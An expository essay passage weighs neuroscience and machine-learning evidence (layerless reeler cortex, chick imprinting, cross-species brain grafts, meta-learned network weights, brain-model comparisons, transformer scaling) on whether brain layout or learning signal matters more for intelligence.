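Changing the input to a cortical region can change how the region is organised without changing its size. In the touch area of the mouse cortex, each whisker has its own cluster of neurons, called a barrel. *A mutant with bilateral whisker to barrel inputs unveils somatosensory mapping rules* (Renier, Dominici and colleagues, 2017) describes mutant mice in which many touch fibres failed to cross to the other side of the brain, so each side received signals from whiskers on both sides of the face. The touch area formed two separate maps, with twice the usual number of barrels, but stayed the same size.

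### A cortex without layers

Reeler mice can't make reelin, a protein that guides young neurons to their places. Without it, neurons that belong in different layers of the cortex lie mixed together at every depth, and the touch area has no layers at all, according to *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* (Guy and Staiger, 2017). Anatomists used to think that the lack of reelin turned the layers upside down.

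The mutation changes where neurons are but leaves their types and connections mostly intact. All the usual types are present, the total number is about normal, and fibres from the thalamus still reach the neurons that would have been in layer 4, wherever those ended up.

Pielecka-Fortuna, Wagener and colleagues (2014), in *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional*, tested how well these mice see and learn. In one task, mice had to swim towards horizontal stripes, which marked a hidden platform, and ignore vertical ones. The team then tilted the two patterns towards each other until the mice could no longer tell them apart.

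| Measure | Normal mice | Reeler mice |
|---|---|---|
| Days needed to learn the task | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Smallest difference in angle they could detect | 11° | 27° |
| Finest stripes they followed with their heads (cycles per degree) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The difference in learning time was not statistically significant, and both groups still remembered the task two months later. But only five normal mice and four reeler mice did the task, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result for fine stripes is also weak evidence about the cortex, because following moving stripes is a reflex that depends on circuits beneath it. Covering one eye for a week was a better test, because this normally sharpens the reflex in the other eye, and that improvement requires the visual cortex. The reflex improved by 19% in normal mice and 20% in reeler mice.

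Other studies found that reeler mice could find hidden food by smell and learn their way around a maze with eight arms, where they started badly but caught up with training. Guy and Staiger conclude that layers as such have no function in processing information. They allow that layers may save space or energy, or keep signals synchronised. A signal in the cortex travels at about 1.3 metres per second, so an extra millimetre of fibre delays it by:

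0.001 m ÷ 1.3 m/s ≈ 0.77 milliseconds

If one fibre is a millimetre longer than usual and its neighbour a millimetre shorter, two signals that should arrive together arrive about 1.5 milliseconds apart. Such errors could add up over several steps. Nobody had measured this in the reeler neocortex, but some neurons in the reeler hippocampus fire with unusually variable timing.

Reeler mice don't isolate the effects of layering, because reelin has other functions. The mice have a shrunken cerebellum and many die young. Reelin also affects how synapses work in adults. In Pielecka-Fortuna and colleagues' study, covering one eye still changed the balance between the eyes in the visual cortex of 140-day-old reeler mice, but no longer did so in normal mice of that age. The mutation had therefore altered how readily connections change, as well as where the neurons were. This might have helped the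 mice compensate for their disordered cortex.

The mild outcome in mice may not carry over to humans. Christopher Walsh's group reported in 2000 that people with mutations in both copies of the reelin gene have a form of lissencephaly, with severe intellectual disability. The missing layers may not be the cause of the disability, since these people also have a very small cerebellum.

Mice with a different mutation, the loss of the gene *Eml1*, allow a more direct test because some of their cortical neurons get stranded in a mass beneath the cortex. *Position-independent emergence of neocortical neuron molecular identity, connectivity and function* (2025) reports that these neurons kept their normal gene activity, formed appropriate long-distance connections and organised themselves into a map of the body. When the researchers silenced the cortex above, the mice could still tell sensory stimuli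 apart, relying mainly on the stranded neurons. An earlier version of the study, *Emergence of neocortical function in heterotopic neurons*, describes the silencing as optogenetic, meaning it used light to control neurons.

Exact layering therefore matters less than most anatomists would have expected. But both mutations mainly change the orderly stack of layers, which birds lack, and largely preserve the chain of neurons with particular connections that birds and mammals share. Testing how much that chain matters would require leaving the neurons in place and connecting them to the wrong partners. Lyu and colleagues did this to one type of smell neuron in flies, but nobody has done it to a whole area of cortex.

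### People with missing brain tissue

Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026), in *The cerebellum specializes for language*, studied a woman known as EG, who has lacked most of her left temporal lobe, probably since birth, and C1, a 14-year-old girl born without a left hemisphere. In most people the left hemisphere dominates language, and the temporal lobe is central to it. Yet EG and C1 both have normal language and cognitive abilities, and their right hemispheres process language instead.

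The right hemispheres of EG and C1 probably expanded a role they would have had anyway. The right hemisphere also responds to language in people with intact brains, and damage to it in infancy can impair language too. For these reasons, Makin and Krakauer disagree that any part of the cortex can do anything. EG and C1 are also unusual, since most children who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities, even though reorganisation should be easiest at that age.

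Some abilities suffer when one hemisphere has to do the work of two. In 2022 Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested 40 people who had lost the use of a hemisphere through childhood surgery. The patients got more than 80% of judgments about words and faces right, but did worse than people with two hemispheres. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* describes people who had lost a smaller area on one side, the part of the visual cortex that helps recognise objects. They had trouble with faces and objects but no specific difficulty with words. Those who had lost tissue on the left did worse overall, possibly because the right side had to take on reading as well.

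People born without a cerebellum are harder to explain for anyone who measures intelligence by total neuron count, because the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described one such person, a 24-year-old woman. She couldn't walk unaided until she was seven, her speech was slurred, and she had never run or jumped, but she could hold a conversation and was married with a daughter. Others born without a cerebellum have more serious cognitive problems, so her case shows only what is possible.

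The effects of early and late damage suggest that the cerebellum may help the rest of the brain develop. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that cerebellar damage harms language more, and for longer, if it happens early, whereas damage to the neocortex has the opposite pattern. If the cerebellum helps to train other regions during childhood, an adult who loses it would keep abilities that a child without it might never acquire.

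Wang and colleagues also tested whether the cerebellum's language areas depend on input from the cortex. Each side of the cerebellum exchanges signals mainly with the opposite side of the cortex, so the right side in EG and C1 lacked its normal source of language input, but it still responded to language. In EG, one region on that side responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and didn't respond in the same way to a difficult memory task. The evidence from C1 is weaker because her scan compared listening to stories with a resting baseline, so some of her response may have been to sound in general. Still, the cerebellum may have more organisation of its own than the ferret experiments suggest the cortex has.

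### Controlling what a young animal sees

Experimenters can also change an animal's experience without operating on its brain. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. Almost all the neurons they recorded in the visual cortex afterward responded only to the other eye, and the kittens saw very poorly through the eye that had been closed. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect. Makin and Krakauer point out that most of these neurons would initially have responded to both eyes, so the experience strengthened some existing connections at the expense of others rather than creating new ones.

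Experience can also do harm if it comes too soon. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, Griswold and Van Hooser opened ferrets' eyes before the normal age. Neurons in the visual cortex later responded to an unusually broad range of speeds and were more active without a stimulus. The age at which a region begins to learn therefore seems to matter. Development normally sets that age, so an engineer who copied only the brain's layout would not reproduce it.

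Chicks are especially useful for such experiments because they can walk and see within hours of hatching, and because they imprint, or become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life. In 2013 Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where two walls were screens. During their first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Wood fed them grain because it doesn't look like a single solid object.

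In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, and measured how long each chick stayed near each screen. The familiar object now appeared from angles the chicks had never seen, which could change its outline completely, but they still tended to stay near it. They had no training on the new views and no other objects to learn from, so a newly hatched chick's brain must already be good at working out an object's shape from a few views.

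The chicks' experience was limited in variety, but it lasted a week. Wood later found that chicks recognised objects well if they had grown up with smoothly moving ones, and very badly if the movement had been jerky. This suggests that chicks learn which views belong to the same object partly by seeing one view follow another. Researchers have since trained artificial networks on simulations of what such chicks see, which allows a fairer comparison with the chicks than training on millions of photographs.

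Chicks also have some preferences before they have seen anything. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hatched chicks in the dark and then showed them moving points of light. The chicks approached points that moved like a walking hen more than points that moved randomly, but they were also attracted to points that moved like a cat, so the innate preference seems to be for animal movement in general. It makes a chick likely to imprint on its mother, and the chick then learns what she looks like. This preference fits Byrnes's description of the steering subsystem, while Wood's results are better evidence about the part that learns.

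### Brain tissue from another species

Transplants can show which part of the brain carries an innate behaviour. In 1988 Evan Balaban, Marie-Aimée Teillet and Nicole Le Douarin replaced sections of the neural tube in chick embryos with the matching sections from quail. Quail cells look different from chick cells under a microscope, so the researchers could check which species each part of the brain came from.

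A chicken's crow is one long sound, while a quail's has several separate notes. Researchers gave testosterone to newly hatched chicks with grafts of quail brain tissue to make them crow early. Some of these chicks crowed in the quail pattern, although they had grown from chicken eggs and had a chicken's throat. Balaban reported in 1997 that grafts in the midbrain changed the sound of the crow, while grafts further back changed the head movements that go with it, and that either could change without the other.

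These results show that inherited differences within particular brain regions can produce different behaviour. They also show that the layout is conserved closely enough for a quail's midbrain to connect to a chicken's brain and control its voice. But neither bird has to learn its crow, so crowing is no better evidence about intelligence than a spider's ability to hunt without practice.

A later transplant experiment is more relevant to learning. Newly hatched chicks prefer the call of a mother hen to that of a mother quail. In 2001 Kevin Long, Grace Kennedy and Balaban found that certain grafts of quail tissue gave chicks the quail's preference. Such a preference influences which animal a chick follows and therefore what it learns about. But the grafts also added new neurons, so the experiment changed both a preference that guides learning and part of the brain's wiring.

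Two studies in 2024 combined cells from rats and mice, whose lineages split roughly 10 to 20 million years ago. In one, Benjamin Throesch, Kristin Baldwin and colleagues injected rat stem cells into early mouse embryos, and rat neurons grew throughout the mouse brain. In some of the mice, the researchers had genetically silenced or killed the animals' own smell neurons. Rat neurons replaced them, passed smell information to the mouse brain and helped the mice find hidden food, though not as well as mouse neurons would have.

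In the second study, Jun Wu and colleagues used mouse embryos that lacked a gene needed to build the forebrain. Rat cells built the forebrain instead, and it grew at the pace of a mouse brain but kept gene activity typical of a rat. Throesch's team also found that rat neurons in the mouse cortex and hippocampus formed on the mouse's schedule.

Rat cells can therefore follow developmental signals from a mouse embryo, so the two species must have kept many of the same signals since they split. We learn less about innate behaviour from the smell experiment than from the quail grafts. Rats and mice both search for food by smell, so the experiment could not show whether rat neurons made a mouse behave more like a rat.

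### Changing only the learning signal

None of these experiments changed the learning signal and nothing else. Other researchers have done so on a small scale by controlling dopamine neurons. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues first taught rats that one cue predicted sugar water. They then presented that cue together with a second one, followed by the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the second cue, because the first already tells them what to expect. A simple version of the learning signal explains why:

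δ = r − (V₁ + V₂)

Here r is the reward, and V₁ and V₂ are how much of it the rat expects from each cue. After the first stage, V₁ equals r and V₂ is zero, so δ is zero and nothing changes. Steinberg's team stimulated dopamine neurons when the sugar water arrived, which made δ positive again, and the rats learned to respond to the second cue. The rats in the comparison groups had the same kind of brain, cues and sugar water, so the added signal caused the learning.

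That experiment changed what the rats learned about one cue. To find out whether the learning signal affects intelligence, researchers would have to change it for much longer and then test the animals on something new. They could raise two groups of genetically identical mice and, in one group, make dopamine neurons respond to new objects as strongly as to food. After a few months, they would restore the normal signal and compare how quickly the two groups solved unfamiliar problems. If the mice differed in what they liked but learned equally fast, the signal would have shaped their goals more than their intelligence.

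The hardest part would be keeping everything else equal, because mice with different rewards would soon behave differently and so see and hear different things. One solution would be to put the mice in a virtual environment for part of each day and show each mouse in one group exactly what a partner in the other group had seen. This would be less realistic, because the mouse shown the recording would no longer control what happened.

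Dopamine is also not the only learning signal. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) distinguishes learning by observation, in which a system learns to predict what it senses, from learning by action, in which it learns what its own behaviour achieves. Wood's chicks seem to have learned about their object mainly by observation. Changing their dopamine might have altered how much they wanted to be near the object without affecting how well they recognised it. A full test would also need to alter prediction errors within the pallium, and nobody knows how to do that selectively.

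The most informative version would change wiring and signal separately and then together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the average errors a mouse makes before it solves a new problem:

| | Normal signal | Altered signal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal wiring | 20 | 30 |
| Altered wiring | 35 | ? |

The altered signal alone adds 10 errors, and the altered wiring alone adds 15. If mice with both changes made about 45 errors, the two effects would add up, and we could ask how much each contributes. If they made 80, the effect of the wiring would depend on the signal, and there would be no single answer to which matters more. Byrnes's account of spider fear suggests that the second result is more likely, because the predictor it describes needs both a training signal and the right connections.

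## What artificial networks show about design and learning signal

Nobody has run that experiment on mice, but researchers can run versions of it on artificial networks, because they can copy a network exactly and change one thing about the copy. Artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, so these experiments show how a difference in design or signal can affect a learner, but showing that the same happens in an animal requires other evidence.

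Most artificial networks start from random weights. Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale University, thinks the success of these networks is weak evidence that minds start as blank slates, because engineers impose the blank slate "by engineering fiat". A fairer test would include networks that start with something like inherited knowledge.

### How far starting weights can make up for design

Bencomo and colleagues ran such a test with 430 networks of four designs. They found good starting weights with two nested loops, a little like learning within evolution. In the inner loop, a network gets a few examples of a task and takes one ordinary learning step. The outer loop tests the adjusted weights on new examples of the same task, then changes the starting weights and step sizes so that the next network will do better after its learning step. This repeats over thousands of tasks.

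In the easiest task, a network had to work out a rule such as "red and small" from five labelled objects. Starting from random weights, the networks got 64% to 73% right, depending on their design and whether the input was pictures or strings of digits. With tuned starting weights, they all got 82% to 86% right, so most of the difference between designs disappeared.

Design mattered more when the new task was unlike the old ones. The team tuned some networks on ancient alphabets only, then tested them on a mixture of unfamiliar alphabets:

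| Network | Tuned on all kinds of alphabet | Tuned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 94.9% correct | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Perceptron | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM, which reads the picture piece by piece | 26.0% | 10.7% |

The convolutional network lost least, probably because its assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together holds for any alphabet.

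Tuned weights could even hurt performance. In another task, the networks had to learn the remainder after division by some number. The team tuned them on divisors up to 20, and all of them failed on divisors from 21 to 40. Given 100 data points, an LSTM with tuned weights had an average squared error of 92, compared with 49 for the same design after ten steps from a random start. The tuned network kept fitting curves like those for small divisors, even though these clearly didn't match the data.

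Bencomo and colleagues conclude that design constrains a network only weakly compared with its starting weights, except when the network has to generalise far beyond what it was tuned on. That exception matters because solving unfamiliar problems is a large part of intelligence. If brains work similarly, inherited connection strengths would help most with the problems an animal's ancestors faced, and a good design would help more with new ones. But the evidence for the exception comes mainly from one test that switched alphabets.

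### Evolving a network that is ready to learn

Animals don't inherit what their parents learned, although the genomic bottleneck algorithm works as if they did. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, kept the two processes apart:

1. Make many copies of a network, each with small random changes to its starting weights.
2. Train every copy for a short time.
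3. Select the three that perform best after training.
4. Go back to the weights those three had before training, and copy them with new random changes.

One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks still performed no better than at the start. But with longer training, they mastered the task in 148 passes through the data, while networks that had not evolved needed 1,597. Shuvaev's compressed networks had shown nearly the opposite on photographs, with plenty of skill before training but no faster learning afterwards. A network can evidently have either innate skill or readiness to learn without the other.

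The journal eLife judged Midler and Vazquez's study, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, "useful" but its evidence "incomplete". In the public reviews, one reviewer asks for a comparison without selection, in which a network repeatedly trains for a short time and then receives random changes. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the speed-up came from evolution. The other reviewer thinks the method is a rediscovery and suspects that evolution made the task easier simply by making the network represent each item very differently from the others.

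The networks also evolved on the same task that was later used to test how quickly they learned. An animal that learns one thing quickly because its ancestors needed to is not necessarily good at learning in general.

### Two kinds of wiring in the mammalian forebrain

Those experiments changed starting weights. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, by Nabil Imam and colleagues, is about the pattern of connections and combines artificial networks with measurements of real brains.

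The measurements cover 182 mammal species from ten groups. The team used the combined volume of the medulla (the lowest part of the hindbrain), the midbrain, the striatum and the region containing the thalamus and hypothalamus as a reference. They then fitted an allometric line for each of the other parts against this volume, as in the earlier studies of brain size. The slope was 1.40 for the neocortex and 0.66 for the olfactory system, which here includes the amygdala as well as the parts that process smell. These slopes show the familiar concerted pattern. If the reference volume grows tenfold, the neocortex grows about 25-fold and the olfactory system less than fivefold.

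The new analysis compared residuals, the deviations from these lines, across brain regions. Species with a larger olfactory system than expected tended to have a smaller neocortex than expected, with a correlation of −0.63, so one deviation accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. The hippocampus tended to be larger than expected when the olfactory system was too, with a correlation of 0.46. In the nine-banded armadillo, which finds its food by smell, the olfactory system is 1.5 times its expected size and the hippocampus twice its expected size, while the neocortex is smaller than expected by a factor of 2.8.

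An armadillo's large hippocampus is harder to explain than its large olfactory system, because the hippocampus takes in information from all the senses. Imam and colleagues think the explanation is that the two systems share a style of wiring. In much of the neocortex, neighbouring places on the skin or retina connect to neighbouring neurons. Smells have no such spatial layout, so the brain identifies each one by a pattern of activity across scattered neurons. The hippocampus seems to store events in a similar way. When a chickadee hides a seed, its hippocampus produces a pattern unlike the one for a hiding place right next to it.

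The team tested whether the information itself favours these two styles by using four networks already trained on photographs, speech, touch and simulated smells. A fifth network, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, models the hippocampus and learns relations between things, so it can infer ones it hasn't seen. The researchers arranged what each network had learned on a flat sheet of 25 by 25 units. For each input, the unit that responded most strongly and its neighbours changed to respond to it even more strongly. After 100,000 repetitions, neighbouring units should respond most strongly to similar inputs, if the network's responses have that kind of order.

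| | Vision | Touch | Hearing | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the map (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| How local each unit's inputs are (0 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The map for relational memory was as disordered as the one for smell.

The most useful result for the argument's fifth premise came from restricting networks to local connections before training. The smell network's performance fell sharply, and the memory network became much worse at generalising. Yet local connections are known to help networks learn from images, sound and touch. A design that suits one kind of information can therefore impair learning from another, even when the learning signal stays the same. A brain that has to deal with both kinds could benefit from having both designs.

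### Where the modelling choices could have produced the result

Imam and colleagues also simulated evolution, and this is the weakest part of the study. Five small networks shared a fixed number of units. A movable boundary separated the networks for vision, touch and hearing, which had local connections, from those for smell and memory, which had scattered ones. Selection could only move the boundary, and it favoured networks according to:

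fitness = s · (score for vision) + (1 − s) · (score for smell)

When s was low, so that smell mattered most, the smell network grew. The memory network grew with it, although its score didn't count, and the other three shrank. This looks like the armadillo. But the researchers divided the units on each side of the boundary equally. If there are N units in total and B of them are on the smell side, then:

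smell = memory = B/2

vision = touch = hearing = (N − B)/3

In the simulation by Imam and colleagues, memory has to grow and vision has to shrink whenever smell grows, whatever the networks compute. They present the simulation only as a demonstration that one developmental control could be enough to explain the pattern in mammals, and it does demonstrate that.

The maps depend on modelling choices too. In the simulated smells, neighbouring receptors had unrelated responses, so the network had no order to preserve. Real smell systems also lack fine order, though some researchers have reported coarse order. The memory network was tested on 45 separate signals that had no meaningful neighbours.

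A more obvious objection is that the networks for vision, touch and hearing had local connections from the start. But the study also trained fully connected networks on each sense, and these still developed local connections for vision, touch and hearing, and scattered ones for smell. This makes it much more likely that each sense's information favours its particular wiring. It also means that a learner can find the right wiring by itself, so inheriting it mostly saves time and data.

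The 182 species also aren't independent tests, since all monkeys inherited much of their brain from one ancestor. The correlations in the 2026 study don't account for this shared ancestry, although a 2007 analysis of much of the same data did. Fruit flies offer some independent support, because fly species with more brain tissue for vision tend to have less for smell.

The study therefore gives good evidence that different kinds of information need different designs, and weaker evidence about why mammal brains vary as they do. It offers little evidence on whether the vertebrate layout is the best way to combine the two designs. Georgia Tech suggested in its announcement that AI systems with this kind of wiring could need far less data and energy, but the study compared the networks' performance and organisation, not the data or energy needed to train them.

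### Comparing networks with brain recordings

Another way to separate design from training is to ask which makes a network resemble a brain. People look at photographs in a scanner while researchers record activity in their visual cortex. The researchers show a network the same photographs and find the weighted combination of its units' activity that best predicts the response at each point in the brain. Then they test how well that combination predicts responses to new photographs.

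*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models, chosen so that the models in each comparison differed mainly in one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well when other things were equal. So did models with quite different learning signals. The pictures a model had trained on made the largest and most consistent difference. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* describes earlier work as evidence that data and learning signal often matter more than design.

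Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner seem to have found the opposite in 2025, when they compared untrained networks. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, making an untrained transformer or fully connected network larger did little to make it resemble the visual cortex more closely, but certain large untrained convolutional networks resembled it almost as much as classic trained models did. These convolutional networks reduced the picture's spatial detail from layer to layer while measuring more features. In their 2025 commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce draw the moderate conclusion that structure alone helps to explain the resemblance.

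Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched automatically for network designs that resemble the brain while their weights are still random. The best of these untrained designs resembled the brain more closely than trained models did. Some also became competitive at classifying images after training, so the resemblance was related to ability. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* reports that the untrained version of a standard convolutional network already came close to rats' pattern of accuracy in recognising shifted and rotated objects.

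The two sets of findings are compatible because a convolutional design gives a network a head start, and training lets a transformer catch up. Bencomo and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten characters, where the difference between designs shrank once the networks had a better starting point.

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* varied model size, amount of training and type of picture within one family of transformers. All three affected how closely a model resembled the human brain, and the effect of each depended on the others. The largest models, trained on the most pictures of everyday human surroundings, came closest. But all the models had the same basic design, so the comparison is better evidence about size than about layout.

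Measuring how closely networks resemble the brain can't reveal much about the effects of their differences, because the resemblance depends mainly on features that nearly all networks share. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that the features shared by many networks with different designs, tasks and training data matched human brain activity best. Fewer than ten of these features were enough to preserve most of a network's resemblance to the brain. A network that predicts brain activity also can't necessarily perform a task. For example, a network with random weights can't identify objects in images until something has learned to use its output.

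### A network with a chick's experience

Justin Wood's chicks recognised an object from new angles after a week in which they had seen no other object. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood tested whether a transformer could do the same with similar experience. They rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained transformers on those images alone. The learning signal rewarded the transformers for representing images seen close together in time in similar ways. After training, the transformers also recognised objects from unfamiliar angles.

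Researchers had thought that transformers needed far more data than animals do, because transformers have few built-in assumptions about space. Convolutional networks have several, and *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, a 2024 follow-up, lists local connections, filters that repeat across the image, and a hierarchy of features. Both kinds of network learned the task. The networks that used time as a learning signal also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks.

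This is some of the best evidence for the view that the learning signal matters most. A simple signal that treats successive views as showing the same thing was enough for networks of different designs. It also fits Wood's finding that chicks need to see smooth movement.

The comparison is still not quite fair to the chicks, because the researchers used labelled images to train a simple classifier that showed what a network had learned, and the chicks received no labels. The chicks also saw a great many images, though with little variety. At ten images per second for 12 hours a day, they would see about three million in a week. Recognising one object also falls far short of the behaviour that leads people to call crows intelligent.

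The learning signal may not need to be very informative either. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that vision models can acquire human-like representations by learning only very broad distinctions. This finding supports the importance of learning, but it does not support Marblestone's idea that evolution had to supply many specialised signals.

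### Research mathematics without a vertebrate layout

The strongest evidence that intelligence doesn't need a brain like ours is that AI systems can now do things like solve problems in research mathematics.

Companies publish few details of their best models, but most language models with public designs are transformers. A transformer repeats one kind of block dozens of times. In each block, a step called attention updates every position in the text with information from other positions, and then a small network processes the result. The main learning signals are also simple. The model first learns to predict the next word, and later training rewards it for correct or useful answers.

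Nothing in a transformer corresponds to a midbrain, a cerebellum or basal ganglia, so the vertebrate layout is not necessary for much of what people mean by intelligence, including some of the hardest reasoning that humans do. Comparing crows with apes supports only much weaker conclusions, because crows also inherited most of that layout.

A defender of the argument could reply that the functions have survived even though the layout hasn't. James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens showed in 2022 that a transformer with a suitable way of representing position is mathematically close to the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, the model of the hippocampus that Imam's team used. If that similarity is more than a coincidence, brains and transformers may need some of the same computations. But this would support a claim about computations, which an engineer could use without copying the layout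 of a vertebrate brain.

Language models learn from text written by people, who have vertebrate brains. That text already contains concepts, proofs and ways of reasoning that human brains took thousands of years to produce. The models' success shows that a system without a vertebrate layout can absorb this knowledge and go beyond it, but not that such a system would have become intelligent if it had started, as our ancestors did, with nobody to learn from.

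### How much of the progress came from design

The transformer is itself a design, so its success doesn't mean design is unimportant. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But growth in computing power contributed more to the overall improvement.

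Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of the gains from better methods, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold over the period. When they tested individual innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could eventually explain came from a single change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and its benefit grew with the size of the training run.

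A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's error depends on the computing power C used in training:

error = C⁻ᵏ

Suppose also that k is 0.05 for an LSTM and 0.06 for a transformer (both values are invented). To match a transformer that used C units of computing power, an LSTM then needs C to the power of 1.2. That is about 16 times as much computing power if C is a million, and about 250 times as much if C is a trillion.

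So the share of progress due to design depends on scale. The benefit of using a transformer is slight in small models but grows large with scale. This resembles Ruthenis's point that the benefit of a bigger brain depends on what kind of brain it is, though LSTMs also kept improving as they got bigger. It also fits Cannell's view in one respect, because scale produced most of the remaining gains once a fairly simple design was in place.

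### Learning from less data

Animals still have one clear advantage over artificial networks, which is that they can learn from far less data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. If a token averages three quarters of a word, each model learned from more than 100,000 times as much language as the child.

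The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency. Language models learn law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no teenager does, and children also learn from what they see and do. Developers have also had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues held a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. The winning entries used a modified transformer and, on the competition's tests, outscored models trained on trillions of words. The winning entries differed from ordinary language models in both design and learning signal, so the result doesn't show which difference helped more.

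Starting weights could also account for part of the gap. Bencomo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network with tuned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same design with random starting weights needed about 20,000. Evolution may have given children a similar advantage, though the small size of the genome limits how much it can encode.

The gap is clearer in vision. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* found that a region of the visual cortex already distinguishes object categories in two-month-old babies. But AI models still make mistakes about pictures that people find easy.

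We would expect this if good vision needs a design that current models lack, but also if the models had worse training for vision, since most of their data and rewards involve text. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train models of different designs on the same pictures with the same learning signal and compare their errors.

### A proposal for innate structure

Dupoux and colleagues want to give AI systems more of what animals inherit. They object that a model learns "essentially nothing" after release, because its weights no longer change, and that human engineers decide what it learns from and when. They propose a controller, called System M, that would make these decisions for the machine, as a child makes many of them without help.

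System M would monitor a few simple signals, such as how uncertain the system is, how much energy it has left, or whether something is looming towards it, and use them to switch the system between watching, acting, planning and replaying memories. It would not process pictures or plan movements itself. Its rules would be innate and fixed, and could be quite simple. A baby's preference for faces, for example, may come down to a preference for a dark T-shape on a light background.

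Engineers would not write these rules by hand. An outer loop, standing in for evolution, would search for the best "genome" φ:

φ* = the φ that minimises L(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

A is the part of the system that learns by observing, and B is the part that learns by acting. The genome sets System M and the starting states of A and B, written A₀ and B₀. Both parts then learn over a simulated life of K steps, and L measures how badly that life went. Each life provides only one data point for the outer loop. A million lives with a million learning steps each would take a trillion steps, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

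Like Byrnes's steering subsystem, System M contains innate detectors and influences what the rest of the system learns. But it also controls which parts exchange information, so it is a proposal about design as well as learning signals. So far it is only a blueprint, with no results to show that it would work. The recent successes in mathematics also make it hard to argue that AI needs such a controller to reason well, so the case for it has to rest on learning quickly from little experience.

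Dupoux and colleagues suggest measuring learning efficiency directly, by counting how many attempts a system needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. If a system with an evolved controller needed far fewer attempts or hours than one without it, given the same data and rewards, that would directly support the fifth premise in machines.
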